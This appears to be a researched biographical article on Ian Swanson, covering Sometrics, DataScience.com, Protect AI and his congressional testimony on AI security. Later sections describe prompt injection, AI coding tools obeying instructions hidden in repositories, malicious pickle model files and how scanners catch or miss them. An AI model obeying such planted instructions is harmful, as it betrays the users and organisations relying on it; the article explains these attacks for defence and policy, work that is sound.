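# Ian Swanson: from Sometrics and DataScience.com to Protect AI and Palo Alto Networks

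## What did Ian Swanson build before he turned to AI security?

Ian Swanson is an American technology entrepreneur who has sold three companies. American Express bought Sometrics, which handled virtual money for online games, in 2011. Oracle bought DataScience.com, which made software for corporate data analysts, in 2018. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which makes security products for AI systems, in 2025. MIT Technology Review's 2026 speaker biography, *Ian Swanson*, also lists executive jobs at American Express and Sprint early in his career, and senior machine learning jobs at Oracle and Amazon Web Services between DataScience.com and Protect AI.

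### Sometrics

Before Sometrics, Swanson was a business development manager at Userplane, part of AOL, according to socalTECH's *Sometrics Raises Funding Round* (2008). He founded Sometrics in 2007 with Joseph Hsieh and Matt Gray, as Dean Takahashi reported in GamesBeat's *Sometrics launches Game Coins virtual goods market for games (exclusive)*.

Sometrics began with audience measurement and added payments later. Developers of small applications that ran inside Facebook or MySpace pasted a few lines of code into their pages, and Sometrics reported who was using them. VentureBeat wrote in 2008 that the data covered page views, installations and removals, and users' age, gender, location and number of friends. Advertisers were wary of social networks because they knew so little about the users, and investors saw a business in providing that information. In socalTECH's *Interview with Ian Swanson,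 Sometrics*, from the same year, Swanson said that 1,500 publishers used the tools, which were free. He planned to earn money by supplying the advertising software to social networks and taking a share of their sales.

In December 2008 Sometrics launched a product for managing virtual currency, which became its main business. By March 2010 the company had supplied players with more than 1 trillion units of currency, according to figures it gave socalTECH for *Sometrics Powers Virtual Currency Efforts* (2010).

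### How game currency becomes revenue

Many online games cost nothing to play. Their publishers make money by selling virtual goods, which players buy with a currency that exists only inside the game. A player can simply pay for that currency by card, phone bill or prepaid voucher, in which case the payment company takes a fee and the publisher keeps the rest. But many players can't or won't pay. The consultancy Glenbrook Partners (2011) cited a comScore finding that 29.7% of social gamers lacked the ability or the means to buy virtual currency with cash. For them the industry had the "offer":

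1. A player who is short of coins opens a page of advertisements inside the game. Each one promises coins for an action, such as filling in a survey or signing up for Netflix.
2. The player completes the action, and the advertiser pays the offer provider, the company that collected the advertisements.
3. The provider's server notifies the publisher's server, and the publisher credits the player with coins.
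4. The provider passes part of the advertiser's money to the publisher.

Sachin Rekhi, who managed offers for the social music site imeem, reported in *Optimizing Offer Providers with Sometrics Virtual Currency Manager* that publishers' share in the last step ranged from 50% to 90%.

Sometrics' tool let publishers manage and compare several competing offer providers. A publisher put one Sometrics tag on its page, added its providers to a dashboard and chose how often each one's offers would appear. Whenever a player completed an offer, the publisher forwarded the notice to Sometrics, which could then show displays, completions and revenue for every provider side by side. The publisher sent more players to whichever provider earned the most. Rekhi advised testing providers for at least a week, because a new provider's fresh offers always did well for the first few days. He complained that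 the dashboard didn't calculate revenue per thousand displays, the number he most wanted, and that setting different rotations for different countries was needlessly complex. He still thought the tool, which was free, was the best on the market. In his experience, the largest gains came from using the test results to bargain for a better revenue split.

By the time of the GamesBeat article, Sometrics had run an offer business for about a year, competing with providers such as Offerpal and TrialPay. As the provider in the steps above, it could keep part of what the advertiser paid. It also charged publishers for new players, whom it found through its Game Coins site. The site rewarded visitors with currency for completing "Missions", such as creating a character in a game they had not tried before. Sometrics' *GameCoins.com* (2010) reported more than 750,000 users gained this way in about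 two months. From October 2010, members could also exchange their coins for Facebook Credits, the social network's own currency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sometrics GameCoins Join Facebook Credits in Virtual Currency Exchange Program* (2010). Press coverage of the company does not include what share Sometrics kept or its total revenue.

The industry had a poor reputation in these years. Glenbrook Partners noted that some offers had led people to install unwanted software or to sign up for recurring subscriptions without realising it. It criticised the industry in general and did not single out Sometrics.

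### The sale to American Express

American Express bought Sometrics in September 2011. VentureBeat reported that the company then served 450 games and 225 million players in 200 countries, and had processed more than 3.3 trillion units of currency. In American Banker's *Amex Continues Innovation Push With Recent Acquisition*, Swanson put the number of players at 250 million.

These numbers make the business sound larger than it was. The audience figure probably counts everyone who played the partner publishers' games. In 2010, SiliconANGLE wrote that 225 million users had *access* to Game Coins, while Sometrics claimed just over one million visitors a month for the site. Each publisher also sets the price of its own game currency, so trillions of units could be worth a modest sum of money.

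Reports differ slightly on how much Sometrics raised. socalTECH's *Sometrics Acquired By American Express, Says Report* (2011) put the total at over $5.25 million, while GamesBeat and VentureBeat both reported $6 million. The higher figure is better supported, because Sometrics broke it down into $2 million from a first round led by the Mail Room Fund, a consortium that included the William Morris talent agency, and $4 million from an October 2009 round led by Steamboat Ventures. Daily Research News Online's *Mickey Mouse Money?* (2009) reported the $4 million round and Steamboat's link to Disney. The total may not include a small earlier investment from Big Sky Ventures.

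American Express bought Sometrics for $30 million. TechCrunch reported the deal first, and American Express confirmed it the same day, according to American Banker's *Amex Buys Virtual Currency Firm Sometrics for $30M*. Neither company would tell VentureBeat how much of the price was in cash and how much was in stock.

American Express wanted Sometrics for Serve, its new digital wallet. Serve users linked their bank accounts and cards to one account and chose which would fund each payment. Jason Hogg, who ran the Serve business, told American Banker that players would be able to buy virtual goods with Serve, and that Sometrics' platform would give people another way to add money to a Serve account. The platform already accepted more than 80 payment methods, including mobile phone billing. American Banker put the US market for purchases inside games at $2 billion a year. GamesIndustry.biz's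 *American Express takes control of Sometrics for $30m* noted that Visa had recently bought PlaySpan, a similar company, so competition may also have been a factor. Hogg also said that Sometrics' managers had impressed his team and that American Express was buying the company partly for its people.

### Claims that rest on the biographies

There is little documentation of what Swanson did next. Hogg's remark about the managers suggests that he probably moved to American Express with the company, and his biographies call him a former executive there and at Sprint, the telephone company. They don't include titles, dates or duties for either job. If he joined American Express at the sale, he could have worked there for a little over two years before founding his next company in January 2014. It is unclear when he worked at Sprint. The only other evidence is in DataScience, Inc.'s *DataScience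 Announces $6 Million in Venture Capital Funding to Drive Company Growth* (2015), which credits the company's founding team as a group with experience at American Express, AOL and Sprint.

The biographies also credit Sometrics with "the industry's first global virtual currency platform", launched in 2008. The MIT Technology Review profile and one that O'Reilly Media (2018) published eight years earlier use nearly identical wording, so they probably draw on the same text and don't confirm each other. Reporting from 2008 doesn't support so broad a claim. According to socalTECH's *Sometrics Launches New Product* (2008), the new platform managed virtual currency from Super Rewards, Offerpal and SocialMedia Networks, three companies that were already in the business. Rekhi, an outside observer, credited Sometrics with a narrower first in *9 Startups to Help You Build Your Virtual Economy*, saying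 it was the first to build a tool that made it easy to test several offer providers against each other.

According to both biographies, Swanson earned a patent for the platform, but neither includes its number, title or year. Several searches for a patent record in his name found nothing. The patent may still exist, but so far the biographies are the only evidence for it.

### DataScience.com as a service

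Swanson's second company started as DataScience in Culver City, near Los Angeles. Its profile on the recruitment site Hired lists Swanson, Colin Schmidt and Jonathan Beckhardt as founders and gives January 2014 as the founding date. Later biographies tend to call Swanson simply the founder.

For its first two years, the company sold analysis by its own staff. Customers connected their data, typed in a question about their business and got an answer from a data scientist. Darrow (2015), in *DataScience scores $6 million to analyze corporate data*, reported that the company had 25 people, most of them data scientists, and that its customers included the speaker maker Sonos. Swanson insisted at the time that he was not selling software, telling Built In, "We scale out the human element of actually doing data science work." By the end of 2015, the company had almost 50 staff and charged a retainer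 that started at $15,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. In return, its teams estimated how much a user would be worth over time, looked for patterns in cancelled subscriptions or went through customer reviews.

Investors put in about $28 million: $1.5 million in seed money, $4.5 million in a round led by Greycroft Partners in June 2015, and $22 million in a round led by Whitehart Ventures that December. The Los Angeles Business Journal treated the $22 million as an extension of the first round, while socalTECH's *DataScience Raises $22M* (2015) called it a Series B. Built In's total of $12 million for mid-2015 looks like a mistake, since subtracting the December round from the later total of $28 million leaves only $6 million.

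The company changed course in September 2016, when DataScience, Inc. (2016) announced the DataScience Cloud, a platform for customers' own data scientists. It presented the platform as a direct competitor to SAS, the long-established maker of statistical software, and described it as the product of two years of work for clients. The company did not explain why it was moving away from a service, but Swanson's earlier remarks to the Los Angeles Business Journal may help explain the change. He had said that every customer already had a data science team and that those teams were at capacity. A company can meet that need by hiring more analysts to lend out or by selling tools that let the existing analysts get more done, and a business that sells tools can grow much faster.

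### From data to a working model

The platform mainly helped companies build and use machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour is learned from data. For example, to predict which subscribers are about to cancel, an analyst collects records of past customers, including whether each of them left. A training program uses a formula with adjustable numbers to predict who left, compares the predictions with the records and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, repeating the process many times. The analyst saves the result as a file, which an application can then load and use to estimate how likely a current customer is to cancel, based on that customer's details.

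Each of these stages needs different tools. A data science platform combines them in shared software where a company's analysts build models, get computing power and put models into use. With the DataScience platform, a team working on the cancellation problem would first connect its data sources, such as a company database and the sales records in Salesforce. The platform supported over a hundred such connections. The team would then search and chart the data to see what it contained. Next, the team would choose its computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle bolsters its cloud business with acquisition of DataScience.com* (2018) describes a simple set-up screen where analysts selected the processing, memory and storage they needed, with the option of graphics processors for heavier AI work. They wrote and trained the model in a notebook, a document that holds code, charts and text.

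In the last step, deployment, the platform placed the finished model behind an API, an interface through which other programs send data and receive an answer. A customer service system, for instance, could get a cancellation estimate during a call. *DataScience.com Rolls Out Extensive Update to Become Industry-Leading Enterprise Data Science Platform* (2017) announced an update that let companies run the platform in their own data centres as well as in the cloud, track versions of their code, and retrain models on a schedule. Models need retraining because those trained on old records get worse as customers' habits change.

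Swanson thought most companies got stuck at deployment. At a conference in early 2018, he asked who in the audience had been working on a model that was still not in use after nine months, and more than 90% raised their hands, according to SiliconANGLE's *This data company is accelerating production to conquer the last mile* (2018). A show of hands at a vendor's talk is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but the question shows that he was selling a way to get models into use. He still believed in human analysts, though they now worked for the customer, and he preferred trained data scientists to "black box" products that turn data into results automatically.

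### The sale to Oracle

On May 16, 2018, Oracle (2018) announced an agreement to buy DataScience.com. It named three of the company's customers: Amgen, a biotechnology company; Rio Tinto, a mining company; and Sonos, which had been with Swanson since the days of the service. Oracle explained the purchase by saying that many companies' machine learning projects fell short because they lacked complete tools, and that it could offer a single platform on its own cloud. Oracle also had a commercial motive. SiliconANGLE noted that Oracle's cloud revenue had grown 32% in the latest quarter, to $1.57 billion, and that Wall Street had expected more.

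Oracle confirmed in a question-and-answer document for customers that the deal had closed and said it expected the DataScience.com team to join. Swanson joined as a vice president for AI and machine learning products. socalTECH's *DataScience.com Acquired By Oracle* (2018) called the sale Swanson's second big exit, but Oracle never announced a price, so outsiders can't tell whether the investors got back more than their $28 million.

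## How did work at Oracle and AWS lead to Protect AI, and what did the company make?

### Oracle and AWS

At Oracle, Swanson oversaw product strategy for the company's AI and machine learning cloud services. He still had that job in March 2019, according to the programme for O'Reilly Media's San Francisco conference. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in 2025 that he left Oracle in 2019 and spent two years at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. An automatically compiled online profile lists him at Oracle until August 2019 and at AWS for about a year and a half, from February 2020 to July 2021.

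Accounts differ on how much of AWS's AI business Swanson ran. In a press release for a conference, Protect AI (2023) said that he had "led Amazon Web Services' worldwide AI and ML business". GeekWire reported that he led the worldwide go-to-market teams for AI and machine learning. Go-to-market teams find customers, sell to them and help them start using the product. The people who designed and ran the products at AWS worked under Swami Sivasubramanian, the vice president in charge of all Amazon's AI and machine learning services, according to IndustryWeek's *Swami Sivasubramanian*. Sivasubramanian was already AWS's vice president of AI in December 2020, when Swanson was also at AWS and TWIML interviewed Sivasubramanian for *re:Invent Roundup 2020 with Swami Sivasubramanian* (2020).

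GeekWire's description is more accurate, and Swanson has used it himself. In *Why We Are Building Protect AI* (2022), a post on Protect AI's website, he wrote that he "led go-to-market functions" for the AI business. His biography on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, calls him a "Worldwide Leader" but also says he was responsible for go-to-market. In the grander description, "business" may simply mean sales, though many readers would think he ran the services as well.

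His job at AWS gave him a view of many companies. In Palo Alto Networks' podcast episode *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), he said AWS had more than 80,000 AI customers. He told GeekWire that thousands of them were using AI at scale, and that he could see security risks but didn't see anybody really solving them. In his 2022 post, he wrote that companies had developed good methods for deploying and monitoring models, but that those methods did too little for security and the largest cybersecurity companies sold nothing designed for machine learning. His own company wanted to fill the gap he described, and other start-ups had noticed it too. In July 2023, *Protect AI raises $35M to build a suite of AI-defending tools* (Wiggers, 2023) named five competitors, including HiddenLayer and Robust Intelligence.

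### When Protect AI began

Swanson founded Protect AI in Seattle with two former colleagues. Badar Ahmed, who became chief technology officer, had been head of engineering at DataScience.com and then a director of engineering at Oracle. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, who became president, had led AWS's AI solution architects, the engineers who help customers design their systems.

GeekWire's 2025 article dates Protect AI to 2021. The evidence for that year comes from boldstart, a venture capital firm that invested early. In *From Inception to AI security leader* (2025), a boldstart partner recalled discussing the idea with Swanson in Hawaii three and a half years earlier, which would be around October 2021. Swanson didn't yet have a pitch deck or a name for the company.

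More evidence supports 2022. Boldstart wrote its first cheque to the company on March 25, 2022, according to the investor's *Protect AI*. Swanson told Wiggers in July 2023 that he and his colleagues had founded the company 18 months earlier, which points to January 2022. Protect AI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), sent to the White House, also gives 2022 as the founding year, as do SecurityWeek, another investor, Salesforce Ventures, and an earlier GeekWire article, from 2024. The founders probably began planning in 2021 and started the company in early 2022.

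### Finding something that companies would buy

Protect AI first worked on adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers can fool a model with carefully chosen inputs. For example, a criminal might adjust a series of payments until a bank's fraud model lets them through. Swanson told GeekWire that the company didn't find much demand. One likely reason is that few companies had suffered such an attack. As late as July 2023, Wiggers wrote that there was no evidence of large-scale attacks on AI models.

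The founders then turned to the models that companies were already running. Many customers were using large numbers of them without knowing what was in them or whether they were safe. The company released its first product, NB Defense, for free in November 2022. It scanned analysts' notebooks for problems such as passwords left in the code, personal data and software licences that ruled out commercial use. According to boldstart's *Protect AI* (2022), existing code scanners couldn't read notebooks properly. Swanson told GeekWire that December that his challenge would be to convince security executives that their current tools didn't cover machine learning.

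That became much easier when OpenAI released ChatGPT, two weeks after NB Defense came out. Swanson recalled that the conversation in every boardroom "flipped overnight", as companies that had been cautious about AI now wanted to adopt it quickly and needed to know how to do it safely.

By the summer of 2023, the company's main product was AI Radar, which kept a machine learning bill of materials (MLBOM) for each of a customer's models. An MLBOM lists the data, algorithms and components behind a model. When Protect AI announced its funding that year, it said that AI Radar updated these lists automatically and kept time-stamped records of who had changed what. If researchers found a flaw in a popular code library, a customer could search its MLBOMs for every model built with that library instead of having to ask each team. Swanson told Wiggers that the company was now concentrating on "practical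 threats" in how companies build their models.

### Funding and acquisitions

Protect AI raised $108.5 million in three rounds:

| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead investors | Employees at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Seed | $13.5 million | Acrew Capital and boldstart | 15 |
| July 2023 | Series A | $35 million | Evolution Equity Partners | 25 |
| August 2024 | Series B | $60 million | Evolution Equity Partners | 75 |

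Bloomberg put the company's value at $400 million at its last funding round, according to GeekWire. Most of the money came from investors outside Seattle whom Swanson knew through his first two companies.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the company also made four acquisitions:

- **Rebuff** was a free tool for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that tricks a language model into disobeying its instructions. Pienaar and Anver (2023), in *Rebuff*, had introduced it only two months before the purchase.
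- **Huntr** was a bug bounty platform, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in software. It had more than 10,000 researchers when Protect AI bought it in August 2023 and narrowed its focus to AI. The first contest offered $50,000 for flaws in Transformers, a widely used code library from the company Hugging Face.
- **Laiyer AI** made LLM Guard, a free program that checks what goes into and comes out of a language model. Protect AI (2024) announced the purchase in January 2024 and planned a paid version. The deal brought in two employees, GeekWire reported.
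- **SydeLabs**, a year-old company in Bangalore, made SydeBox, which automatically attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. All nine of its employees joined, according to Soper (2024), in *Protect AI makes another acquisition, swooping up security startup SydeLabs*.

GeekWire's 2025 article has Huntr as the first purchase, but Protect AI dated the Rebuff deal to July 2023, a month earlier.

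Some investors were uneasy about these purchases because Protect AI hadn't raised much money. It made all four before its Series B round, when it had raised at most $48.5 million. Swanson argued that a start-up can move faster by buying small teams, as long as they don't cost tens of millions of dollars. He also wanted to offer a full set of products early on, because customers didn't know this new market and would find it easier to buy from one company than to compare many. Protect AI didn't disclose what it paid for Laiyer AI or SydeLabs, so it's hard to judge whether the purchases were good value. But they quickly widened the range, which Protect AI said in its Series B announcement had grown from one product to five in a year. The five included SydeBox and Sightline, a threat feed that relied on research by Huntr's members.

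### How a model file can carry malicious code

Most organisations build AI systems with data, models, code libraries and tools from many outside sources. Together these make up the AI supply chain, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. In December 2022, for instance, test versions of PyTorch, a popular library for building models, came with a component that an attacker had altered to collect information from users' computers. Tools can also have dangerous flaws without being tampered with. Protect AI's researchers found one in MLflow, a program for managing models, that could have given an attacker full access to a company's cloud account.

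The models themselves are a less obvious danger. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats also store instructions for rebuilding the model from them. The best-known is pickle, a standard format of the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions to call a function, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to copy passwords or install malware.

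The victim may not notice anything, because the model still works. In a demonstration published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, the author took a safe model and added a command that read his Google Cloud credentials. The altered model ran the command and then made its prediction as usual. Swanson described a real case on the 2026 podcast. Someone had published a model under the name of a well-known healthcare company, and users downloaded it tens of thousands of times. When a user loaded it on a cloud service, it tried to steal the user's account credentials. He didn't name the company or say how many people lost their credentials.

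Model scanning is meant to catch such files before anyone loads them. Protect AI released a free scanner, ModelScan, and followed it in January 2024 with a commercial product, Guardian. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Guardian added scanning methods of the company's own. A scan of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The scanner identifies the file's format. If the file is an archive with other files inside it, the scanner unpacks them, since attackers sometimes hide code in compressed parts.
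2. It reads the stored instructions without carrying them out, so that any malicious code stays inactive.
3. It picks out the functions that the file would call when loaded.
4. It compares them with a list of functions that a model shouldn't need, such as those that run commands on the operating system.
5. It reports any matches and how serious they are. In the SANS demonstration, ModelScan rated the added command "critical". Guardian can also block the file automatically.

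A model file that passes a scan can still be a poor choice for the job. Suppose a bank downloads a language model for a customer service chatbot, and the scan finds no hidden code. The chatbot might still reveal one customer's details to another if asked in the right way. The bank can look for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking its own system. A tool such as SydeBox, or Protect AI's later product Recon, sends the chatbot many hostile prompts and records which ones succeed. The bank can then fix the application, choose a different model or decide not to launch.

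Once customers are using the chatbot, runtime protection checks every message before it reaches the model and every answer before it reaches the customer, and blocks those that break the bank's rules. The red teaming results help the bank decide which rules it needs. Protect AI's runtime protection product was called Layer. The checks slow the system down a little. For AI coding tools, Swanson has suggested a delay of about a tenth of a second.

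### What the scans of Hugging Face found

Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of AI models, and anyone can upload a model. It already had its own scanner when it partnered with Protect AI in October 2024 and began using Guardian as well. Visitors can see the scan result for each file and open a detailed report, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, the folders where users publish their work. Guardian flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, nearly 4% of the repositories had a flagged issue.

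Guardian flags any file that could run arbitrary code, whatever its author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The 51,700 flagged models could therefore include some with unusual but harmless functions. The company didn't say how many were malicious, and it acknowledged that it was still working to reduce false alarms and missed threats. In a submission to the White House two weeks earlier, it gave a much lower figure, writing that its own researchers and others had identified "thousands" of models on Hugging Face with hidden attacks that either run code on loading or are built into the model's structure.

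Huntr members had sent in more than 200 reports of new ways to attack through model files, and Protect AI used them to improve Guardian. One report described a flaw in Keras, another popular library, and Guardian warned Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public.

Independent researchers have found that scanners that rely on lists of forbidden functions can miss malicious files. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrated this with test files that ModelScan passed as safe. Hugging Face, however, shows users results from more than one scanner. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced that its results would also appear on the site.

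## What has Swanson argued in public about securing AI?

On December 12, 2023, Swanson testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security. The subcommittee wanted advice on the work that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed just over a month earlier, had given to the Department of Homeland Security and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The official transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also contains the views of three other witnesses: Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM, Timothy O'Neill of the technology company Hitachi Vantara and Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne.

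Swanson asked the members whether they would eat a slice of cake without knowing who had baked it, what was in it or how it had got there. He thought they probably wouldn't, and said they should be just as careful with AI systems.

### The argument he made to Congress

Swanson (2023), in *Testimony of Ian Swanson*, set out the argument more fully in writing:

1. **Models are assets.** An organisation should protect its machine-learning models as it protects its databases, laptops and networks. Banks have used models to detect fraud for more than a decade, and Swanson believed that millions were running across the United States.
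2. **Few organisations could list the models they run.** He asked whether any company or agency could produce a complete inventory, with each model's stage of development, the data it processed and the people who worked on it. At the hearing he answered his own question: "Likely not."
3. **Many models depend on the same open-source parts.** This could lead to a breach like SolarWinds, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program, and thousands of organisations, including US government agencies, installed it.
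4. **The law should therefore make AI's makers and users "see, know, and manage" their risk.** They would need systems that reveal threats inside their models, an MLBOM and regular scans to locate each problem, and written plans for responding to it.

The PyTorch attack a year earlier had shown that the danger from shared parts was real, but Swanson gave no figures on how many organisations lacked an inventory. Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas doubted that anyone could keep records on so many models. Swanson replied that it was possible and necessary, and that software from Protect AI and other companies could already do it. When Luttrell asked how this would reach a small flower shop in Texas, Swanson admitted it was a challenge. He had also said that any rules should be realistic and shouldn't restrict innovation to the largest companies, but he didn't explain how a legal duty would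 work for a business with no security staff.

### Three recommendations

Swanson's first recommendation was a government standard for machine learning bills of materials (MLBOMs). He argued that the existing software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components, didn't properly cover the data, algorithms and training behind an AI system. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help develop a list that did.

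He also asked the government to protect open-source AI software and to require federal agencies to follow standard security practices when they used it or contributed to it. A Senate bill, S. 3050, already proposed bug bounties for the large general-purpose models that the Defense Department was adopting, and Swanson wanted Congress to extend them to every kind of AI asset. He cited a flaw that researchers in a bounty programme had found in a model registry, the system where a company stores its models. An attacker could have used the flaw to alter or steal the models, or to reach other sensitive systems.

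Swanson cited a report by the software company Synopsys to show how much AI depended on open-source software. In his written testimony, he wrote that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big data *systems* use open-source software. At the hearing, he said that 80% of the *components* in AI are open source. These measurements differ because a system with a single open-source library would count towards the first figure even if its owner had written everything else.

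Finally, Swanson urged Congress to keep listening to start-ups, not only to large technology companies. He pointed out that a start-up, OpenAI, had shown the world what AI could do.

All three recommendations would have helped Protect AI, which already sold an MLBOM product, owned the bug bounty platform Huntr and was a start-up. Swanson didn't mention Huntr when he recommended bounties. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to look for support from people who don't share it.

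### What became of the proposals

The MLBOM idea has since received that kind of support. On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of the other six G7 countries issued it together, in collaboration with the European Commission. It has 50 entries in seven groups, including:

- each model's producer, version, architecture and training methods, and any earlier model it was built from;
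- where each dataset came from, how its creators collected and labelled it, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted data;
- how data moves between the parts of the system and any outside services;
- the security controls in place and where to find known flaws.

This covers the data, algorithms and training that Swanson said an ordinary SBOM missed. But the G7 group's list differs from his proposal. The group wrote that the list is voluntary and not a standard, and treated the new entries as an addition to the ordinary SBOM because AI systems "are also software systems". NIST, the partner Swanson had named, is not among the publishers. The group didn't cite Swanson or Protect AI, so there is no good reason to credit his testimony for the list.

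Companies may still face legal duties under other rules. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasted the voluntary list with similar obligations under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. In July 2026, CISA and its partners also updated the general list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It replaces a US government list from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, and applies to all software, including AI software.

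The G7 group warned that a list of components does little unless an organisation connects it to tools that check those components for known flaws. Swanson had made much the same point in 2023, when he discussed scanning and repair together with the MLBOM.

CISA has urged developers of open-source AI to remember the lessons of open-source software, in a post listed on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. This is advice, whereas Swanson wanted mandatory practices for federal agencies and a wider bounty programme.

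### MLSecOps

Swanson calls the approach he recommends to companies MLSecOps, or machine learning security operations. In January 2026 he told the Palo Alto Networks podcast that Protect AI had "helped coin" the term about four years earlier. That is his own account, but he has certainly promoted the term. He used it in his testimony, and Protect AI's *Posts by Ian Swanson* lists a March 2024 article called "How MLSecOps Can Reshape AI Security".

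MLSecOps is a play on DevSecOps, the practice of checking software's security throughout development instead of only at the end. A team that applies MLSecOps scans a model when it arrives from outside, attacks the finished application before launch and monitors it in use. In *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?*, an article based on the podcast, Swanson gave three reasons why AI needs its own version. Models work with probabilities, so they are harder to predict than ordinary programs. They can contain hidden behaviours, and they often come through long supply chains that the user can't see.

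In the same article he gave chief information security officers (CISOs) three tasks: find every model, test the models as well as the applications around them, and get AI researchers and security staff to work together. He illustrated the last with a call he had joined at one of the world's largest software companies. The AI researchers said the discussion didn't apply to them because they were only experimenting. Their security colleagues then asked whether they were downloading outside models, training them on customer data and running them in the company's cloud. The answer to each was yes, so the experiments could expose real data even if no customer used the results.

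### The bank with 93,000 models

As evidence for the first task, Swanson described on the podcast a meeting with a bank he identified only as one of the top ten. He asked the security team how many models the bank had in use, and they guessed hundreds. They then messaged the bank's AI teams, who said about 93,000. In his article he wrote of a gap of more than 90,000 models at a "financial institution", presumably the same bank. He said CISOs typically guess 100 to 150 models when the true number is in the tens of thousands.

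Outsiders can't check these anecdotes about unnamed companies, and Swanson was selling those companies security products. Some details change between tellings. On the podcast, Swanson said users had downloaded the fake healthcare model tens of thousands of times. In the article, he wrote of several models with fake brand names, some of which users had downloaded "thousands of times".

Even if the bank's figure is right, it may mean less than it seems to. The AI teams could answer the question with a message, so somebody at the bank had a count even though the security team didn't. That is still a serious problem, because security staff can't check models they don't know about, but it is easier to fix than a bank losing track of its models altogether. Swanson also didn't explain what counted as a model. If the 93,000 included every retrained version, the number of separate models could be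 much lower.

### Does AI need its own security rules?

Several people at the 2023 hearing were wary of treating AI as a special case. Garbarino said AI is software "at its core" and CISA should fit it into existing programmes. O'Neill warned against new frameworks and test sites that would duplicate other agencies' work, because manufacturers, especially small ones, would have to satisfy several sets of requirements. Moore said CISA should speed up its existing work instead of "reinventing the wheel". But she agreed with Swanson that an organisation needs to know where it uses AI, and she wrote that traditional security controls alone may not be enough.

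CISA had already argued for securing AI with ordinary methods. Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, called AI "a type of software system" in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post that MeriTalk dated to August 18, 2023. They argued that AI developers should follow Secure by Design, CISA's principle that manufacturers must make products safe from the start of design and not leave customers to add protection later. They also argued that models and their data should go into ordinary SBOMs, and that programs that load model files should block untrusted code, as other programs do. On this view, the malicious model files that Protect AI scanned for are a new example of an existing software security problem.

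Lai and Spring accepted that some attacks are specific to AI. For example, someone can alter an image slightly so that a car's vision system misreads it, and the usual checks on a program's input don't deal with this well. But an attacker who wants to change a model's answers can also break into the computer that runs it. They concluded that defences specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

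In his testimony, Swanson supported Secure by Design and said CISA should explain in practical terms how to apply its practices to AI. CISA had extended its guidance to makers of AI that October, as Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported. Swanson quoted the agency's admission that some of the practices might need changing for AI. At the hearing he told Representative Troy Carter of Louisiana that AI is "not just code" but also involves data and a complicated process of training and deployment, and so calls for different tools and techniques.

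Swanson and CISA disagree less than they seem to. Swanson is right about tools, because a program that looks for mistakes in source code can't replace red teaming. But new tools don't require a separate set of rules. CISA now presents AI red teaming as part of established software testing, and the G7 list extends the SBOM instead of replacing it. Garbarino later asked Swanson in writing whether NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk was enough to keep AI secure. His answer would have helped show how far he disagreed with CISA, but the committee had not received one when it published the transcript.

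Stamos argued that Congress should regulate what AI does to people, not the models themselves. If an insurer discriminates against a customer, the law should punish the discrimination, whether or not a model was involved. He doubted that rules for a few large developers could prevent misuse, since his students at Stanford were already building generative models as class projects. He wasn't answering Swanson directly, and a duty to keep an inventory is much lighter than the kind of rule he opposed, control over who may build a model. But he also said, describing attacks he had dealt with, that American companies were paying ransomware gangs more than $2 billion a year and that many of the gangs got in through common weaknesses in older Microsoft networks. A mid-sized company with little money for security might do better to fix those weaknesses before it buys a model scanner.

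### Agents and loss of control

Swanson told Congress that no government agency or business should have AI "without proper security of AI", and on the podcast in 2026 he said almost the same about companies. Few people would disagree with the principle, but his slogan doesn't help with the difficult part, which is deciding how much security is enough.

His view of the main danger has changed more. On the podcast he said the biggest risk of 2026 was AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools and other software. "We've given AI arms and legs," he said. He was meeting seven to ten CISOs a week, and their main worry was agents that employees build inside services such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, where the security team may not see them. He advised companies to find each agent and check its identity, permissions and tools.

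He gave AI coding tools as an example. He estimated that they made his developers about 30% more productive, but said that a tool might follow instructions an attacker had hidden in a code repository. He compared the tools to a Formula 1 car, which a trained driver can handle and his 16-year-old daughter would probably crash. He proposed checking everything the tools read and write, whoever is using them.

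In this example, as in most of his public statements, Swanson treats AI as an asset that a company has to protect from attackers. At the 2023 hearing, Representative Carlos Gimenez of Florida brought up the *Terminator* films and worried about machines fighting each other over the power grid. Swanson answered that attackers would go after the supply chain. When Gimenez pressed him, he again described a human attacker, one who manipulates the model that predicts faults in an energy pipeline so that it misses dangerous pressure and the equipment fails. He recommended recording which models run in critical infrastructure and testing them under attack.

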